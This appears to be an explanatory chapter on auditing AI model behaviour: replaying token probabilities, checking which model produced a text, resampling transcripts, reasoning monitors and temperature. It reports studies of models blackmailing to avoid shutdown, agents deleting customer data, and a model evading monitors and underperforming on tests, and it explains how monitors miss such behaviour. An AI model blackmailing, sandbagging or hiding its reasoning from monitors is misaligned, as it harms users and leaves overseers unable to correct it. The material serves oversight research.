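With these tokens and the weights, an investigator can run the model once over the whole transcript and recompute the probabilities at every position, to within small rounding differences. This doesn't require the model to repeat its original choices. If the token that identified the wrong customer had a probability of 2 per cent, the choice was unlucky given the text before it. If the probability was 90 per cent, the same text would usually lead to the same mistake. The cause may still lie in an earlier sentence that made the wrong customer likely.

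Commercial systems don't always keep enough information for this. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released that September, describes a system that monitors the model's reasoning and actions. Some requests from programmers carry no lasting conversation identifier, so the system can check each request but can't link them into one record or automatically pause the conversation. OpenAI also promises some customers that it won't keep their data, which can prevent it from later explaining in detail why it stopped a conversation.

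### Checking which model wrote the text

A log that names a model is useful only if that model produced the text. *TOPLOC* (2025) points out that a provider could secretly retrain the model, add hidden instructions, or use less precise numbers to save money. Outputs can also change by accident. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug at Anthropic that went unnoticed for weeks, although it kept the system from choosing the most likely tokens and sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English prompts.

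Rerunning the prompt and comparing the two texts is a poor check because, as *IMMACULATE* (2026) explains, one small numerical error can change a token and everything after it. Karvonen and colleagues avoid this by feeding the provider's text to a trusted copy of the model and checking one token at a time. After a mismatch, the copy continues from the provider's token, so the mismatch doesn't affect the rest of the comparison.

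Their method uses the seed. Instead of dividing a line from 0 to 1 into slices, most current software samples by adding a random number to each logit and taking the highest total:

chosen token = the token i with the largest z_i + T × g_i

Here g_i is a random number from the Gumbel distribution, so the probability of choosing each token is exactly its softmax probability. Someone with the same seed can generate the same random numbers. The table uses the logits from the France example at T = 1, with made-up values for g_i.

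| Next token | Logit | Random number | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 2.5 | 0.1 | 2.6 |
| a | 1.35 | 1.2 | 2.55 |
| located | 1.0 | −0.3 | 0.7 |
| Lyon | −1.0 | 0.9 | −0.1 |

The checker predicts "Paris". If the provider returned "a", whose total is only 0.05 lower, rounding could explain the gap. If the provider returned "Lyon", the gap is 2.7, which is much too large for rounding to explain. The checker averages these gaps over many tokens and compares the result with the average gap in trusted set-ups.

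In tests by Karvonen and colleagues, over 98 per cent of tokens matched exactly. With no more than 300 output tokens, the method almost perfectly identified models whose weights had been cut to 4-bit numbers. Smaller changes were harder to detect. When the tests mixed two types of GPU, normal variation in one Qwen model made a temperature of 1.1 hard to distinguish from 1.0.

Other methods compare records of the model's activations, and one version by Karvonen and colleagues needed only two tokens to detect 4-bit weights. But matching activations show only that the model processed the text, so a dishonest provider could write the text some other way and then run the model on it. All these checks also require a copy of the weights, so customers can use them on open models but not on most leading commercial ones. An answer that passes a check may still be wrong, because the right model can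 make mistakes.

### Restarting a transcript

Investigators can find out whether an action was typical by restarting the model many times from the same point and counting how often the action occurs. They can also find the sentence that made the action likely by repeating this from different points. *Thought Branches* develops this method, following *Thought Anchors* (2025), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers.

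Suppose an agent wrote ten sentences of reasoning and then deleted a customer's files. The table shows invented results from 100 restarts at each of four points.

| Text kept | Runs that delete the files |
|---|---|
| Prompt only | 4 |
| Prompt and sentences 1–5 | 6 |
| Prompt and sentences 1–6 | 71 |
| Prompt and all ten sentences | 98 |

Deletion is unusual for this prompt, with a 95 per cent interval for its rate of about 2 to 10 per cent. Chance could easily explain the difference between 4 and 6 but not the rise to 71, so the investigators should look closely at sentence 6.

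If a restart removes an idea, the model may write it again later. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) therefore resamples repeatedly until the idea stays out of the rest of the reasoning. It tests four open models on a blackmail scenario like Anthropic's, in which the model faces being shut down. For each model, it takes 20 chains of thought that led to blackmail and runs 100 restarts for each sentence, at a temperature of 0.7.

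Some chains contained sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". Removing these sentences usually took one to four attempts and hardly changed what the models did, although a reader would naturally take them as the motive. The measured effect was about as large as moving a 50 per cent chance by two to four points. Sentences that formed a plan had a larger effect. This is good evidence that the models didn't need to write about survival to choose blackmail, though it doesn't rule out that something similar influenced them without appearing in the text.

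Macar and colleagues also found that editing a transcript by hand can understate how much an idea affects the model's output. When they inserted their own sentences to discourage blackmail, the effect was usually small. Sentences with a similar meaning that the model itself produced at that point had larger effects, and some kinds stopped blackmail entirely. A handwritten sentence may fit the context so badly that it doesn't influence what the model writes next.

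Resampling takes a lot of computation. Restarting a 200-sentence transcript 100 times from each sentence requires 20,000 runs. Even 100 restarts per sentence are too few to measure the rate of a very rare action.

Restoring an agent's earlier state requires more than restoring its text, since its actions change files and databases. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) built a simulated online retailer that can return to any earlier state. Their program repeats every recorded action and checks that every result matches byte for byte. A second model then replaces one action, and the original agent continues from there five times. They also run five restarts with the original action, because an agent may succeed on a second attempt by luck. If four of five runs succeed with the new action and one of five with the old, the replacement is credited with raising the success rate by 60 percentage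 points.

The best of 13 models averaged 51 points on 62 failures, though the differences between models were too uncertain to rank them. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best at diagnosing failures afterwards but was the weakest of five models at preventing them by supervising an agent live, when it didn't know whether the run would fail. Canale and Soulis chose failures that recurred when they restarted the agent, so their results don't cover one-off mistakes. Outside a simulation, nobody can undo an action such as sending an email to test what would have happened without it.

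OpenAI used resampling to compare models before release. It took 54,218 past conversations in which its employees had used a model for coding, kept each up to the last turn, and had both GPT-6 Astra and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol write a new ending. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without permission, in 34 of Astra's endings and 73 of Sol's, a difference too large to put down to luck. The absolute rates are less certain, because they depend on what the monitor detects and on how the models behave when another model simulates their tools. The possibility of a test came up in Astra's reasoning in 9.6 per cent of cases and in Sol's in 2.8 per cent. When OpenAI left out the cases where either model had shown signs of this, Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer serious flags.

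The monitor flagged neither model in its most severe category, which covers actions that are part of a broader harmful plan. By the 3/n rule for tests without failures, this supports an upper limit of about 1 in 18,000 on the rate of behaviour that the monitor would flag in this category.

### How much written reasoning reveals

Resampling can show whether a model's reasoning affects its answer, but reasoning that affects the answer may still omit other influences on it. Macar and colleagues gave a 14-billion-weight version of DeepSeek-R1 multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a professor's supposed opinion, that favoured a wrong answer. They selected 40 questions on which the hint made the model choose that answer more often, by at least 10 percentage points. For each question, they chose a chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

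They then copied the first part of that chain into a prompt without the hint and had the model continue. The model gave the hinted answer more often as they copied more sentences, and the rate usually rose gradually. The word "Wait", which often introduces a correction, was 30 per cent less common in the hinted chains. The hint had therefore influenced many small steps, each of which could look like ordinary reasoning. A monitor reading such a chain could follow the argument but might never learn why it took that direction.

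In September 2026, OpenAI reported that Astra's reasoning was less useful to monitors than its predecessor's. OpenAI had GPT-5.6 Sol answer questions about what a model had done, such as whether a hint had changed its answer. Sol was given only the reasoning, only the actions and outputs, or everything. The score measured how well it detected the behaviour while avoiding false alarms. Monitors given the reasoning did substantially better than those given only actions. But for Astra, scores based on reasoning alone were lower than for the previous model at most lengths, and scores based on everything also fell, while scores based on actions alone rose.

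Much of the decline came from shorter reasoning that left out the evidence a monitor needed. Sometimes Astra wrote almost no reasoning. The gap narrowed when OpenAI compared longer chains of reasoning of the same length, but it remained on two of the tests. In those cases, a change to the prompt shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave a plausible justification that seemed unrelated to the change.

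Astra can also do more without writing out its reasoning. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated that, working this way, it could solve half of mathematics problems with a time horizon of 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate the figure.

OpenAI also tested whether models could follow instructions about the form of their reasoning, for example to use only lower-case letters. For chains of about 1,000 tokens, Astra succeeded 60.9 per cent of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1 per cent and GPT-5.5 Thinking 1.7 per cent. Astra's result weakens one reason for trusting models' reasoning, which was that models had little control over it. The result doesn't show that Astra disguises its reasoning in normal use.

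Astra sometimes avoided detection when OpenAI instructed it to. Monitors that also saw its actions did much better on sabotage tasks than those that saw only its reasoning. They were much less reliable at detecting deliberate underperformance on tests, because a wrong answer looks the same whether or not the model could have done better. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stresses that most of these findings come from tests in which the model was instructed to evade monitoring, and that overall Astra broke safety rules less often than its predecessor. It also calls for ways to audit models that don't rely only on their written reasoning.

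Critics draw stronger conclusions. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, expects this kind of monitoring to stop serving its purpose within a year. *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next* disputes OpenAI's claim that Astra can't hide complex reasoning inside ordinary text. OpenAI's tests found no such ability, but they covered only certain tasks, so they are stronger evidence that the ability is limited than that Astra lacks it entirely.

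Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes a longer-term worry about looped transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation between tokens. Several safety experts fear that other companies will extend the technique until models no longer reason in readable text. OpenAI is "quite confident" that Astra's greater control over its reasoning doesn't come from a change in architecture. The experts are mainly concerned about future models, so they and OpenAI could both be right.

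### What readings of activations add

A model has activations even when it writes no reasoning, so they can reveal what the text omits. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that the Jacobian lens showed the words "secretly" and "trick" in a model that researchers had trained to write malicious code. Investigators who have kept the tokens and weights can also recompute the activations of an old transcript and examine them with newer tools.

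OpenAI already uses activations to monitor some high-risk requests. A classifier looks for patterns that suggest the model is about to produce harmful content. If it finds them, the system pauses the reply, runs a separate check on the content, and then blocks the reply or lets it continue. The pause limits the harm from a false alarm, since a harmless reply is only delayed.

The same arithmetic applies to these alarms as to any others. A classifier also has to be trained for each model, because the patterns differ. It may miss behaviour unlike its training examples, so a normal reading is only weak reassurance. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial understanding among the risks of interpretability.

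### Whether a lower temperature is safer

Companies can also try to prevent unusual outputs by lowering the temperature, which makes unlikely tokens rarer. But if the model's most likely token is wrong, a lower temperature makes that mistake more common.

Suppose a customer-support model chooses between two actions. In 90 per cent of cases it gives the right action a probability of 95 per cent at T = 1. In the other 10 per cent it has misunderstood the company's policy and gives the wrong action a probability of 60 per cent.

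| Temperature | Mistakes in the 90% it understands | Mistakes in the 10% it misunderstands | Mistakes overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 60% | 10.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.3% | 69% | 7.2% |
| 0 | 0% | 100% | 10% |

Lowering the temperature from T = 1 to T = 0 barely changes the total number of mistakes here, but it changes which customers they affect. At T = 0, every mistake falls on customers with the misunderstood type of case, and asking again doesn't help them. If the misunderstood cases involve large payments and the others only small ones, the lower temperature could do more damage overall. With different probabilities, the lower temperature could be clearly better.

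Consistent mistakes are easier to find, because a single test of the misunderstood case at T = 0 will reveal the problem. But sampling can provide a warning while the system is handling a live case. If the system draws three answers at T = 1, they differ 72 per cent of the time in the misunderstood cases and 14 per cent of the time in the others, so it could send cases with differing answers to a person. At T = 0 the answers would all be the same, but the system could get a similar warning by checking the token probabilities before temperature is applied.

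Neither warning works when the model is confidently wrong. In Nowak and colleagues' study, for example, changing the temperature would have prevented few of GPT-4.1's mistakes. A company can instead limit what a mistake can do. If its software holds every refund above £500 until a person approves it, the model can't send that money on its own at any temperature.
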